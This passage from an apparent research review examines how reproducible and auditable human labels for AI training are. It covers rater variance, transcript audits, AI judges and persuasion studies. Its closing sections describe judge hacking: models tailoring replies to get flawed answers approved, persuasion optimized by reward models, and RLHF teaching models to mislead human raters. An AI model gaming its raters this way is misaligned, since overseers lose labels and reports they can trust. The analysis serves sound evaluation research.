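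Many of these differences are only in wording. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that gpt-4o-mini gave distinct outputs about a quarter of the time at deterministic settings, but the measure counted wording and ignored meaning. A rater's label is more likely to change when the reply contains different information, and that happens often with open questions. Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, gave eight leading models the same 100 pieces of customer feedback and asked three questions, such as what the top three problems were, ten times each. They compared every pair of runs with a measure called theme churn:

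churn = 1 − 2 × matching themes / (themes in first run + themes in second run)

Average churn ranged from 0.62 for the most stable model to 0.88 for the least stable. If each run lists five themes, a churn of 0.62 means that about two of them match. The figure depends heavily on how similar two names must be to count as the same theme. In a repeat of the test, the most stable model's churn was 0.36 under a loose matching rule and 0.81 under a strict one. Still, a rater who asks which inputs could make a function fail is also asking for a short list, and an input such as the empty list may appear in only some of the answers.

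Replies vary less when the model has to choose from fixed options. In *Large language models for post-publication peer review* (2026), ten repeated runs on two labelling tasks gave average kappas of 0.885 and 0.760. But in one setup, Llama 3.3 gave the same labels in all ten runs and was right only 31% of the time.

Freezing a model's output doesn't make it more accurate either. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three AI judges check whether summaries were consistent with their source articles, and measured accuracy as the average of the success rates on consistent and inconsistent summaries. The best judge scored 79.4% in an ordinary run, 79.2% with random sampling switched off, and 80.6% with a majority vote over three runs. The other two judges showed the same pattern. A stored critique is likewise one of many that the model could have written, and a laboratory that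 keeps only one can't average over the others.

### How many raters an item needs

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the items. When several raters each score an item once and the laboratory averages the scores, the variation from everything else shrinks:

reliability = item variance / (item variance + other variance / number of raters)

Suppose, for illustration, that the item variance is 0.40 under both methods. The other three parts add up to 0.40 for dialogue and 0.25 for a fixed critique, because all raters read the same critique. A single label then has a reliability of 0.40 / 0.80 = 0.50 with dialogue and 0.40 / 0.65 = 0.62 with the critique. To reach 0.80, the laboratory needs four raters per item with dialogue and three with the critique.

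A reliability near 0.50 is realistic for a single human rating. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), individual ratings of AI-written interpretations had reliabilities between 0.49 and 0.55. That version of the statistic does not account for differences in how strict the raters were.

Other tasks are harder to rate reliably. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) recruited 124 people to rate 200 finished conversations on 18 qualities. In each conversation, one person recommended films to another. A single rating had a reliability of 0.30 for the accuracy of the recommendations and 0.12 for how human the recommender seemed. With about five raters per conversation, these figures rose to 0.69 and 0.41. By the formula above, reaching 0.80 would take 10 raters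 for accuracy and about 30 for humanness.

Müller and colleagues split the variance into parts for the conversation, the rater and everything left over. No rater rated the same conversation twice, so the leftover part combines rater-by-item and session variance.

### Errors that look like reliability

The reliability formula counts anything that shifts all raters' labels the same way as a property of the item. An error in a shared critique, such as failing to mention the empty list, therefore raises measured reliability.

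Suppose such errors are unrelated to the answers' real quality and add 0.10 to the item variance in the example. The measured item variance under the critique is then 0.50, of which only 0.40 reflects quality. Suppose also that dialogue produces no shared errors.

| Raters per item | Dialogue: measured reliability | Critique: measured reliability | Critique: share due to real quality |
|---|---|---|---|
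| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Very many | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

With two or more raters per item, the dialogue labels follow real quality more closely than the critique labels do, even though the critique labels appear more reliable in the first three rows. Adding raters cannot raise the critique labels above 0.80. With one rater per item, the critique labels are slightly better.

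The example makes dialogue look better than it should, because an assistant can tell every rater the same falsehood. To compare the methods properly, a laboratory would have to measure the errors raters share under each method by checking labels against known correct answers.

### Agreement on suggested video labels

*Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo, 2026) shows how hard it is to interpret a rise in agreement. Eighteen volunteers marked when events began and ended in surveillance-style video clips, named each event, and classed it as normal or abnormal. Each person labelled five clips from scratch. For another five, they started from pre-annotations (segments and labels proposed by a model), which they could edit. Like a fixed critique, the pre-annotations came from one unchanging system.

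| | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per clip | 190 seconds | 146 seconds |
| Agreement between annotators | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Agreement with the consensus | 0.63 | 0.64 |

The agreement scores use adjusted mutual information, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when two people divide a clip the same way. People who saw the suggestions agreed more with one another but hardly more with the consensus.

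The consensus was also a weak standard. Gutiérrez and colleagues built it from all six people's labels for a clip, including the label they were testing, and on average three of the six had seen the suggestions. If the suggestions had misled those three, the consensus would have moved towards the mistake. The study had no answer key, so its results can't establish whether the labels became more accurate.

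Among people who saw the suggestions, the spread of end times for matching events was 42% lower, while the variety of event names was almost the same. Gutiérrez and colleagues therefore think the suggestions mainly guided people's timing. That may not explain the higher agreement score, though, because the score was based on 25-second blocks of each clip, and moving a boundary by a second or so would seldom change a block's label.

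The editing records are somewhat reassuring, because people relabelled about half of the suggested segments and left only 24% unchanged. But they never deleted a segment, so they may have kept to the model's outline while correcting its details.

### When raters repeat their own labels

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) is one of the few studies in which raters labeled the same items twice. Raters compared pairs of chatbot answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair drew on stored information about the rater. Ten raters repeated some comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices.

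| First choice | Comparisons repeated | Same answer preferred again |
|---|---|---|
| "Slightly better" | 29 | 58.6% |
| "Much better" | 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 75 | 68.0% |

The raters judged stored answers without talking to an assistant, so the changes came from the raters themselves. The researchers then used only the "much better" choices to build and test their reward model.

Changes in one person's labels can also follow a pattern. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) describes an expert who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled each segment with one of seven story roles. Months later, the expert divided the texts in much the same places but labelled the segments differently in every myth. The labels came in much the same sequence both times but started one step apart. Averaging would handle such a shift badly because the changes are not independent across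 segments.

### The cost in training

Random variation weakens the preferences that a reward model learns from. Suppose raters would prefer answer A with probability p, but a share e of their choices flips at random. The recorded probability is then

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = 0.5 + (1 − 2e)(p − 0.5)

If a fraction e of labels flip, the margin over an even split shrinks to (1 − 2e) times its original size. With 15% of labels flipped, a 60% preference becomes 57%. The uncertainty in a measured share falls with the square root of the number of labels, so the laboratory needs 1 / 0.70², or about twice as many labels, to measure the preference with the same relative precision. The increase is larger for clear preferences, and a 90% preference, which becomes 78%, requires nearly four times as many labels.

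Repeated ratings give a rough estimate of e. If each choice flips independently with probability e, a rater's two choices agree with probability 1 − 2e(1 − e). The 68.0% agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* then implies that 20% of labels are flipped, and the 73.9% agreement for strong preferences implies about 15%. These estimates come from ten people's ratings, and they are somewhat high because the researchers counted a switch to "about the same" as a change.

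These calculations apply only to random flips. If the 15% of labels that are wrong all came from critiques that left out an edge case, buying more labels would not help, and the reward model would learn to ignore edge cases.

### Attempts to repeat human evaluations

Language researchers have tested reproducibility on a larger scale in the ReproHum project, where laboratories repeat published human evaluations of language systems. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025) bring together the results from 2023 to 2025 in *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*. They use the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the original and repeated scores as a percentage of their mean, corrected for small samples. They rate reproducibility as good for values up to about 10, medium up to about 30, and poor above that. Of the 26 evaluations in their table,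 8 had good reproducibility, 13 medium and 5 poor.

One of the poor results came from people who checked scientific definitions for factual errors and could search the internet. The table shows how often both evaluators found an error in each system's definitions.

| System | Original study | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| SVM | 16% | 57% |
| GeDi | 33% | 51% |
| DExperts | 67% | 54% |

The original study found large differences between the systems, and the repeat found almost none. Each evaluator could decide what to look up, much as a rater decides what to ask in free questioning. But each study had only two evaluators, so two unusually strict people could also explain the result. When Belz and colleagues gave the task to AI models as a check, the models ranked the systems in the same order as the original study.

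Results reproduced almost perfectly on a simpler task, in which people saw two rewordings of a sentence and picked the one closer in meaning to the original. Two laboratories repeated the evaluation with 120 people each, and both found the same ranking of the four systems as the original study. Across the project, evaluations tended to reproduce better when they had more raters, offered fewer possible answers, or asked for comparisons instead of direct scores. The two least reproducible results came from tasks that asked people to count things in a text.

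These figures describe average scores for whole systems, which hide much of the variation in individual labels. A developer who trains on single labels should therefore expect more noise than the ReproHum results suggest.

### How to measure the session part

Nobody seems to have measured how much labels from dialogue vary between sessions, so the claim that dialogue makes labels less reproducible is plausible but untested.

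The four-group experiment on accuracy could also measure the session variance if raters labelled some items again about a month later, without seeing their first labels and with the assistant's version and settings unchanged. The session variance is half the squared difference between a rater's two scores, averaged over all the repeats. For example, scores of 8 and 6 contribute 2² / 2 = 2. Researchers could then subtract the session variance from the leftover variance to find the rater-by-item variance.

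Three kinds of repeat would show where the changes come from.

| What happens the second time | What can change the score |
|---|---|
| The rater rereads the first conversation | The rater's judgment |
| Software asks the rater's original questions again and shows the new replies | Judgment and replies |
| The rater starts a new conversation | Judgment, replies, choice and order of questions, and stopping point |

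Suppose the three session variances were 0.05, 0.08 and 0.15. Changes of judgment would account for 0.05, new replies for about 0.03, and new questioning for about 0.07. A script would then remove more of the variation than stored replies would.

In the critique group, researchers would need several critiques of each item, written independently by the same model and each read by several raters, to separate differences between critiques from differences between items. A mistake that appears in every critique would still count as item variance, and researchers could detect it only by comparing the raters' labels with the known correct labels.

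The experiment would need about 290 repeated labels per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 80% and 70% agreement, and more if a few raters supplied most of them. The time between sessions could also bias the estimate of how much labels vary from one session to the next. The estimate could be too low after three days, because raters may remember and repeat their first answers, and too high after several months, because they may have become more skilled. Researchers could vary the gap at random and check whether the estimate changes.

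## Whether an auditor can check a label from its transcript

A label may be good even if other raters would not reproduce it. If the laboratory kept the conversation, an auditor could read it and perhaps confirm that the rater had good grounds for the label. Supporters of free questioning can therefore accept some loss of reproducibility, provided that auditors can check the labels from the transcripts.

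### Four separate checks

Checking a label can mean four things, and a record may pass one check and fail another.

| Check | Fixed critique | Free questioning | Scripted questioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the record complete? | Match the stored text to the version number on the label | Compare the transcript with the server's log of every session and reset | The same, and confirm that every required question appears |
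| Does the record support the label? | Only partly, because nothing shows which sentence the rater relied on | Often, if the questions reveal what the rater doubted | Yes, if a written rule turns the recorded results into a label |
| Do the same questions get similar replies? | Nothing to ask again, since the text is stored | Only with the same assistant, settings and resets | The same, but software can do it automatically |
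| Does a new rater reach the same label? | Show the same text to someone else | Start a new conversation, which will take its own course | Run the script again with someone else |

In the sales example, the rater who asked about the formula, refunds and long lists left a complete record. The assistant's replies were true and supported the label "correct", and the same questions would probably get similar replies again. But the label was wrong, because the function fails on an empty list.

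An auditor can't easily establish that a transcript is complete. A rater who dislikes a reply can close the window and start again. If the laboratory stores only the session that ended in a label, an auditor may be reading the last of five attempts without knowing about the other four. The server therefore has to log every session a rater opens, including abandoned ones. Even then, the server can't record a web search on the rater's phone or a question to a colleague.

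### Reasons the rater never stated

A transcript contains a rater's questions but not necessarily the reasons for the label. A rater who asks three questions about refunds and then enters "incorrect" may have found a problem with refunds, or may have spotted the empty-list error while reading the code and never mentioned it.

The laboratory could ask every rater to write down a reason, but people can sincerely explain choices they did not make. In an experiment in *Aligning to Illusions*, 50 people compared pairs of chatbot answers and then justified their choices. Four times per person, the justification page showed the rejected answer as if the person had chosen it. People failed to notice 91% of these swaps.

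One participant had preferred an answer that linked Lucifer's name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The next page swapped in the other answer, which called Lucifer itself a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information". Explanations written after an unnoticed swap were about as long as genuine ones and took about as long to write, so an auditor could not have identified them by length or writing time.

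The page showed only one answer, which made the swap hard to notice. Raters who can still see both answers and their own choice would probably notice it more often. The paper also suggests having raters state their criteria before they choose. An auditor can then compare those criteria with the label, although a rater may still decide on other grounds.

### How well outsiders recover a judgment

No study seems to have had auditors re-label training items from other raters' conversations with an assistant. The closest evidence comes from Anthropic's red-teaming data, described in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), in which 324 people tried to get an AI assistant to say harmful things. They chose their own questions, decided when to stop, and rated their success from 0 to 4, much as raters do in free questioning.

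Three reviewers then read each of 1,000 transcripts and rated the attacker's success on the same scale. Fleiss's kappa was 0.32 for the attacker and reviewers together. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker. The reviewers therefore agreed slightly more with one another than with the attacker.

Some of the disagreement probably arose because the researchers deliberately left "harmful" undefined. Four years later, *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), a review of 76 red-teaming papers, still urged researchers to state their criteria for harm and explain how they had validated their evaluators. Anthropic published the 38,961 conversations it collected, so outsiders can apply a stricter definition to the same transcripts.

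Chu, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search*, asked whether outsiders could tell how satisfied someone was with a conversation. Fifty-one people brought their own questions to a chat-based search service in which other people played the AI. The users rated their satisfaction from 0 to 4. Groups of three outsiders later read the conversations and tried to rate satisfaction from the user's point of view.

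| Outsiders' ratings | User agreed with all or most of them | User agreed with the lone dissenter | User agreed with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous, five grades | 61.7% | – | 38.3% |
| Split two to one, five grades | 47.9% | 37.0% | 15.2% |
| Unanimous, satisfied or not | 90.8% | – | 9.2% |
| Split two to one, satisfied or not | 63.8% | 36.2% | – |

A unanimous panel usually judged the user's satisfaction correctly. When the panel split, the user agreed with the minority more than a third of the time, so an auditor who always followed the majority would often wrongly overrule the user.

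Discussion made the outsiders agree with one another but barely increased their agreement with the users. After two rounds of revision and a meeting, the outsiders' kappa on the five-grade scale rose from below zero to 0.96, while their agreement with the users' ratings rose only from 33.3% to 34.6%. A laboratory that lets its auditors talk until they agree could therefore report excellent agreement among them and still know little about what the original raters thought.

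Chu and colleagues looked more closely at 33 conversations in which the user and the outsiders differed by at least two grades. In 29 of them, the user gave the lower rating. Eight users thought the replies were too short and three thought they were too long. Two complained that the replies came too slowly, which a reader could not see in a transcript without timestamps. Another eight gave no reason.

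Satisfaction labels are harder to audit than correctness labels, because only the user knows how satisfied they were. If a rater labels the sales function "correct", an auditor can prove the label wrong by running the function on an empty list, without knowing what the rater was thinking. The auditor has no such test for a rater's preference between two well-written answers.

### A reliability of zero

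Outside ratings with low reliability can appear to have none, depending on the statistical model. Müller and colleagues recruited raters to score film-recommendation conversations on 18 qualities. A simple model that separated differences between conversations from all other variation gave a single rating a reliability of 0.00 for 17 of the 18 qualities. A model that also estimated each rater's strictness gave figures from 0.12 to 0.30.

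Müller and colleagues blame differences in strictness between raters. Suppose one rater scores two conversations 4 and 5, and another scores them 2 and 3. Both think the second conversation is better, but their scores for each conversation differ by two points. The simple model treats that gap as noise, which can hide the difference between the conversations. The other model can estimate the gap because each person rated about ten conversations.

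This explanation is incomplete because differences in strictness also lower the reliability calculated from the second model, and each rater received a random set of conversations, so the two models should have given similar results. Krippendorff's alpha, another agreement measure that penalizes differences in strictness, was 0.28 for the accuracy of the recommendations. The zeros may therefore come from how the simple model fitted sparse data. Even so, a reliability of 0.30 is too low for an auditor to depend on one reader.

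The ratings of different qualities were also correlated. For example, readers who thought a recommender was trustworthy also tended to give high scores for satisfaction and intention to use the system. An audit form with 18 questions may therefore record a reader's overall impression many times.

### Questions about specific events

Readers might agree more if they were asked whether a particular event happened. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Inter-Agent Influence* while checking an AI scorer. AI agents tried to persuade other agents to make decisions such as approving flawed code, and the scorer recorded the tactics. People recruited online then checked the scorer's work, with two reading each of 53 transcripts.

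On yes-or-no questions, such as whether an agent had made a threat, the pairs agreed 68% of the time, for a kappa of 0.27. On whether the scorer had classified a statement correctly, they agreed 76% of the time, but kappa was only 0.14. Most of the classifications were right, so two people who usually answered "correct" would have agreed about 72% of the time by chance.

Smith and colleagues read 48 of the cases in which people had rejected the scorer's findings. Twelve were clear mistakes by the scorer, and almost all the others came from ambiguous instructions. One question was whether an agent had offered to change its proposal. The scorer counted offers made at any point, while people counted only those made before the other agent rejected the proposal. A clearer rule could remove much of this kind of disagreement.

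In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) got much better agreement on 114 conversations between people and companion chatbots. Coders marked whether each message showed specific behaviours, such as a user claiming that only the AI could meet their needs. The median alpha was 0.76 across the 36 behaviours and harms for which the researchers could calculate it. One of the lowest figures, 0.53, was for compulsively returning to the chatbot, which may be harder to recognize from a single message.

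The coders were five of the paper's own authors, who had practised on five transcripts and discussed their disagreements after each of two rounds. Training may therefore explain as much of the result as the choice of behaviours. The median alpha of 0.76 is also hard to reconcile with the median raw agreement of 76.5%, because yes-or-no codes with that much raw agreement cannot have an alpha above about 0.53. The two medians may come from different sets of messages, so the 0.76 needs some caution.

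In a smaller example, *Four Bridges* (2026), three annotators used a shared rubric to classify deception in 24 runs of a game between AI agents and reached an alpha of 0.71. A laboratory that wants similar agreement about labelling sessions could train its auditors and give them questions they can answer from the transcript, such as "Did the rater ask which inputs could make the function fail?" rather than "Was the rater thorough?", which leaves each auditor to set their own standard.

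### How long an audit takes

The sessions that Michael and colleagues ran with judges and experts averaged about 1,000 words. An auditor who reads 250 words a minute needs about four minutes to read one, compared with 36 seconds for a 150-word critique.

| Amount read | Conversations of 1,000 words | Critiques of 150 words |
|---|---|---|
| All 100,000 | 6,700 hours | 1,000 hours |
| Random sample of 598 | 40 hours | 6 hours |
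| Random sample of 299 | 20 hours | 3 hours |

These figures exclude the time needed to study the items and assume a separate critique for every label. If five raters share each critique, 100,000 labels involve only 20,000 critiques, which take 200 hours to read. But an auditor who has read every critique knows only what the raters were shown, and still has to compare the labels with the items.

Few laboratories would read everything, so the sample size matters more. If a share r of sessions are bad and the reader recognizes a share d of the bad ones, the chance of catching at least one in n random transcripts is:

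chance = 1 − (1 − r × d)^n

If 1% of sessions are bad and an auditor recognizes every bad one, the auditor must read 299 transcripts to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. An auditor who recognizes only half of the bad sessions must read 598. If only 0.1% of sessions are bad, even an auditor who recognizes all of them must read about 3,000 transcripts, which takes about 200 hours.

An auditor who finds nothing wrong in 299 transcripts can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of sessions are bad, which still allows about 1,000 bad sessions in 100,000. False alarms also add work, because someone has to separate them from the real problems. If 1% of sessions are bad and the reader wrongly objects to 5% of the good ones, a sample of 299 will contain about three real problems and 15 false alarms.

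A simple random sample of sessions also comes mostly from the busiest raters. In Ganguli and colleagues' red-teaming data, about 50 of the roughly 300 participants produced about 80% of the attacks. An auditor who wants to check every rater should draw some sessions from each.

### AI models as readers

An AI model could read all 100,000 transcripts, but the results may depend on which model reads them. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* compared AI judges on four sets of human-labelled answers. In three of the sets, judges picked the better of two answers, and a different model was most accurate on each (90.0%, 85.7% and 74.2%). One of the stronger models, MiniMax-M2.7, changed 14.7% of its verdicts on one set when the researchers swapped the order of the answers.

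Asking the same model several times and taking a majority vote helped little, because it kept making the same mistakes. If its errors were independent from run to run, their correlation would be 0, and if it always failed on the same items, the correlation would be 1. The researchers found correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models. A standard formula shows what this does to a vote of K runs with error correlation ρ:

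equivalent independent votes = K / (1 + (K − 1) × ρ)

At a correlation of 0.95, five votes are equivalent to about 1.04 independent votes, and at 0.68 to about 1.34. In line with this, the smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five. Juries of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent. Most of the models tested were small or mid-sized. Newer models are more accurate, but they can still repeat their mistakes.

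An AI reader is also a poor substitute for a new human rater. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested AI judges on COVID-19 claims that people had already judged, using the same debate and consultancy formats. With a standard prompt, the AI judges reached the same verdict as the person 67.9% of the time after a debate and 52.2% after a consultancy. Either could be wrong when they disagreed, so an auditor can treat a mismatch only as a reason to recheck the item.

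Some transcripts may also mislead an AI reader. Elasky and colleagues warn that the later parts of a one-sided conversation can contain misleading support for a bad answer or push an AI judge towards agreement. A labelling session would be one-sided in this way if the assistant kept defending a mistake. AI readers may also be more reliable on simple decisions than on scores. In *RealCompanion* (2026), an AI judge's agreement with a human reader had a kappa of 0.80 on a yes-or-no decision and 0.55 on a graded scale.

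These weaknesses matter less if the AI reader only selects transcripts for people to check. The AI scorer that Smith and colleagues used did well on clear cases. When both human readers gave the same answer, they agreed with the scorer 91% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues found that open models detected 12 of 14 behaviours satisfactorily. However, a fifth of the messages in their tests contained the target behaviour, and they caution that a larger share of a detector's alarms would be false where the behaviour is rarer.

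For example, suppose an AI reader catches 90% of bad sessions and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. If a fifth of the sessions are bad, 82% of its flags are right, but if 1% are bad, 15% are right. In a batch of 100,000 sessions with 1% bad, it would flag 900 bad sessions and 4,950 good ones. People could read all the flagged sessions in 390 hours, compared with 6,700 hours for the whole batch. They would also need to read a random sample of the unflagged sessions to estimate how many bad ones the AI had missed.

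The AI reader's log needs to be as detailed as a scripted session's, including the reader's raw replies and model version. Otherwise, an auditor may be unable to tell whether a rise in flagged sessions came from the raters or from the AI reader.

### Why the questioner can know more than the auditor

A rater can have better grounds for confidence than anyone who reads the transcript later. The theory of interactive proofs, which Zhang and colleagues applied to conversations with language models, explains why. The verifier, who asks the questions, can be confident only if they know that the prover, who makes the claim, could not predict the questions.

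Suppose an assistant gives a rater 40 test results for a program, and half of them are false. The rater picks five at random and reruns those tests. The chance that all five reruns match the reported results is about 2%, so a rater who sees five matches has strong evidence that fewer than half of the 40 results are false.

An auditor who only reads about the same five passes has much less evidence. The rater might have picked the five easiest tests, rerun 20 and deleted the failures, or told the assistant in advance which results to get right. Any of these could leave the same transcript as an honest check.

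Cryptographers deliberately use this gap in zero-knowledge proofs, which let a prover convince a verifier that they know a secret without revealing it. In the standard interactive versions, someone who doesn't know the secret can still produce a convincing transcript by choosing the questions first and then making up answers to fit. The verifier is convinced because the prover had to commit to something before hearing the question. An outsider can't tell from the transcript alone whether events happened in that order.

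The usual remedy is to let neither side choose the questions. A hash function turns any text into a number that looks random, and anyone can repeat the calculation. If the hash of the prover's opening statement determines the questions, an outsider can confirm that nobody chose them by hand.

This remedy is weak for a labelling session because a dishonest laboratory could keep rewording the assistant's opening statement until the hash happened to select five tests with true results. At a 2% chance per attempt, it would need about 42 attempts on average. Cryptographers avoid the problem by making the chance of success so small that no computer could make enough attempts, but five tests are too few to make the chance that small.

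A public draw at a later date works better. Before the draw, the laboratory publishes a hash covering the assistant's claims, the full list of possible questions, and the rule for turning the drawn numbers into a selection. Any later change to these would change the hash. Once the numbers are public, anyone with the files can check that the session used the right questions. The laboratory also has to publish the list of planned sessions in advance, so it can't quietly drop the ones that went badly.

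Drawing a script's questions with a public random number can convince outsiders that the draw was fair, because they can recompute it. A sealed question pool already provides part of this protection. When raters question freely, their questions come from their own doubts, so nobody can recompute them from a public number. An auditor then has to trust the rater's claim that the questions were a fair test, or repeat the checks.

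The problem mostly affects labels that approve an answer. If the record for the sales function contains an empty list and the resulting error, anyone can run the code and confirm the label "incorrect", regardless of how the example was found. The label "correct" depends on how well someone searched for errors, which is much harder to prove to an auditor.

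## Whether models learn to game raters who converse

Training rewards whatever raters approve, so a model can score higher by making fewer mistakes or by making mistakes that raters miss. Researchers call the second judge hacking, and it requires no intention to deceive. If raters approve a broken sales function slightly more often when its comments sound confident, training will make confident comments more common.

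### Which words the trained model writes

Opportunities for judge hacking depend on who writes the text on the rater's screen. A frozen model is one that developers leave unchanged while they train another.

| Arrangement | What training can shape |
|---|---|
| Fixed critique from a separate, frozen model | The answer |
| Fixed critique from the model in training | The answer and the critique |
| Chat with a separate, frozen assistant | The answer |
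| Chat with the model in training | The answer and every reply, each written after the rater's latest question |

If the assistant shares weights with the graded model, it belongs in the second or fourth row, because every update to one changes the other. A frozen helper offers some protection, but the answer it reads can still mislead it. For example, a code comment claiming that the shop always has sales might lead a frozen critic to omit the empty list from its critique, or a frozen assistant to repeat the claim in a chat.

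The setup in the last row gives a model the most opportunity to game the rater. Suppose the model that wrote the sales function also answers questions about it. A rater who asks about refunds reveals that they are worried about refunds and have not yet thought of empty lists. A long, accurate reply about refunds may use up the time they would have spent finding the real error. If such replies lead to more approvals, training will reinforce them.

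Adapting to the rater helps a model only if different reassurances convince different raters. Suppose half the raters are programmers and half are beginners. Suppose also that a technical reassurance gets the faulty function past 60% of programmers and 20% of beginners, and a simple one gets it past 20% of programmers and 60% of beginners. A model that gives every rater the same reassurance then gets the function past 40% of them, while one that chooses the more convincing reassurance for each rater gets it past 60%.

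Conversation also makes judge hacking harder in some ways. The rater can ask for evidence or expose a contradiction. The whole session gets only one label, so training gets little information about which of ten replies affected it. These obstacles probably slow judge hacking, but they would not stop a tactic that works on most raters.

### Whether conversation persuades more than text

Persuasion experiments test whether a model has more influence over people when it can talk with them. In the largest, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 19 language models argued for assigned positions on 707 political issues. British adults rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after either talking with a model or reading a 200-word message from one.

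Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the 200-word message with OpenAI's GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive with GPT-4.5. The differences were 2.9 and 3.6 points, which implies that the messages moved opinions by about 7 points and the conversations by about 10. About 40% of the effect of a GPT-4o conversation remained a month later. But the conversations lasted nine minutes on average, so people who had them probably received more arguments than people who read the message.

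Other researchers found no such advantage. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) ran two US experiments with GPT-4, one on immigration with 1,862 people and one on school teaching with 1,819. A six-turn conversation changed opinions about as much as a single message, and tailoring the message to the reader made no clear difference. *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (Havin and Kleinman, 2025) reports a smaller experiment in Hebrew, in which people changed 19.2% of their answers after chatting with a bot and 18.4% after reading a bot's paragraphs.

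These results conflict less than they seem to. Argyle and colleagues measured effects mostly between 2.5 and 4 points. A 41% advantage on effects that small would be 1.0 to 1.6 points, but their experiments could reliably detect only differences above about 1.5 to 2 points. Havin and Kleinman had 50 people in each group, so the margin of error on the difference between groups is at least seven points. Neither study can rule out a relative advantage like the one in the British experiment.

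Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined 12 results from seven studies and found no significant difference in persuasiveness between one-shot messages and interactive formats. They counted eight results as one-shot and four as interactive, although their table of studies lists seven and five. When they also controlled for the language model and the topic, one-shot messages were significantly less persuasive, but they warn that a statistical model with so many factors may overfit 12 results.

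Each of the 12 results in their analysis compares AI persuaders with human ones, so the analysis tests whether AI's lead over people is larger in conversation, not whether conversation makes AI more persuasive. If conversation made people and AI more persuasive by the same amount, the analysis would show no difference between the formats.

### More information or a better fit

The amount of information may explain much of what remains. Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Across persuasion strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more opinion change. At that rate, ten extra claims would account for the whole gap between conversation and message. When they told a 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under other instructions.

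The experiments that found no advantage also fit this pattern. Argyle and colleagues checked that the core arguments were much the same in every format. Their weakest format was a "motivational interview", in which the model drew out people's own reasons for changing their minds and supplied no new information. In Havin and Kleinman's experiment, a second model shortened each of the bot's messages. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, and also predicted which human persuaders did better. These are mostly correlations, and an experiment that gave both formats the same number of claims would be a stronger test.

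Hackenburg and colleagues gave models people's initial opinions and reasons, and sometimes their age, gender and politics. Tailoring to this information raised persuasion by only 0.4 points on average and never by more than one point, which suggests that the gain from adapting to each rater may be much smaller than in the example with programmers and beginners. However, the models could respond to doubts people raised during the conversation with or without this information, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of responding to them.

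Political persuasion is also only loosely comparable to labeling. Participants gave opinions that no answer key could settle, and nobody had asked them to look for errors, whereas a rater can test the sales function by running it. The finding most relevant to labeling is that where prompting and further training made the models more persuasive, their claims also became less accurate. A rater who cannot check 25 claims in the time available may be swayed by some false ones.

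### Optimizing the replies

The effect of optimizing a model for approval matters more than an untrained model's influence. In their consultancies, Khan and colleagues made the consultants more persuasive without retraining them. They sampled several versions of each argument and kept the one that a second model rated most convincing. The judge was an AI model that questioned the consultant between arguments.

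The consultants defended right and wrong answers equally often. Suppose a consultant convinces the judge 80% of the time when defending the right answer and 60% of the time when defending the wrong one. The judge's accuracy is then (0.80 + 0.40) / 2 = 60%. If selection raises those rates to 90% and 80%, accuracy falls to 55%. If a consultant always convinced the judge, accuracy would be 50%.

Khan and colleagues observed this kind of decline. When they selected each argument from more versions, consultants improved more at defending wrong answers than right ones, and the judge became less accurate. With 16 versions per argument, AI judges were right 54% of the time, little better than guessing, so the ability to ask questions did not protect them from a persuasive consultant. In debates, where each expert faced an equally persuasive opponent, the same selection helped the expert with the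 right answer more, and judges became more accurate. But the researchers did not apply the same selection to a text that the judge could not question, so conversation may not have caused the decline.

Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations with people to train a reward model to predict how much each reply would change a person's opinion. In new conversations, the software generated at least 12 possible replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This made two open models 2.3 points more persuasive on average. A small model with this selection was at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o.

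The selected replies contained only 1.15 more factual claims per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, that would explain about 0.35 of the 2.3 points, so the reward model must also have rewarded something else. Limiting the number of claims would therefore not remove every opportunity for a model to game raters. With models already heavily trained by their developers, the same method added only 0.6 points.

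### Training on people's judgments of finished answers

The best-known evidence that training can lead models to mislead human raters comes from a study whose raters had no AI assistant. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two models of about seven billion parameters by reinforcement learning from human feedback. One answered questions about stories from QuALITY and argued for its answers, and the other wrote Python programs.

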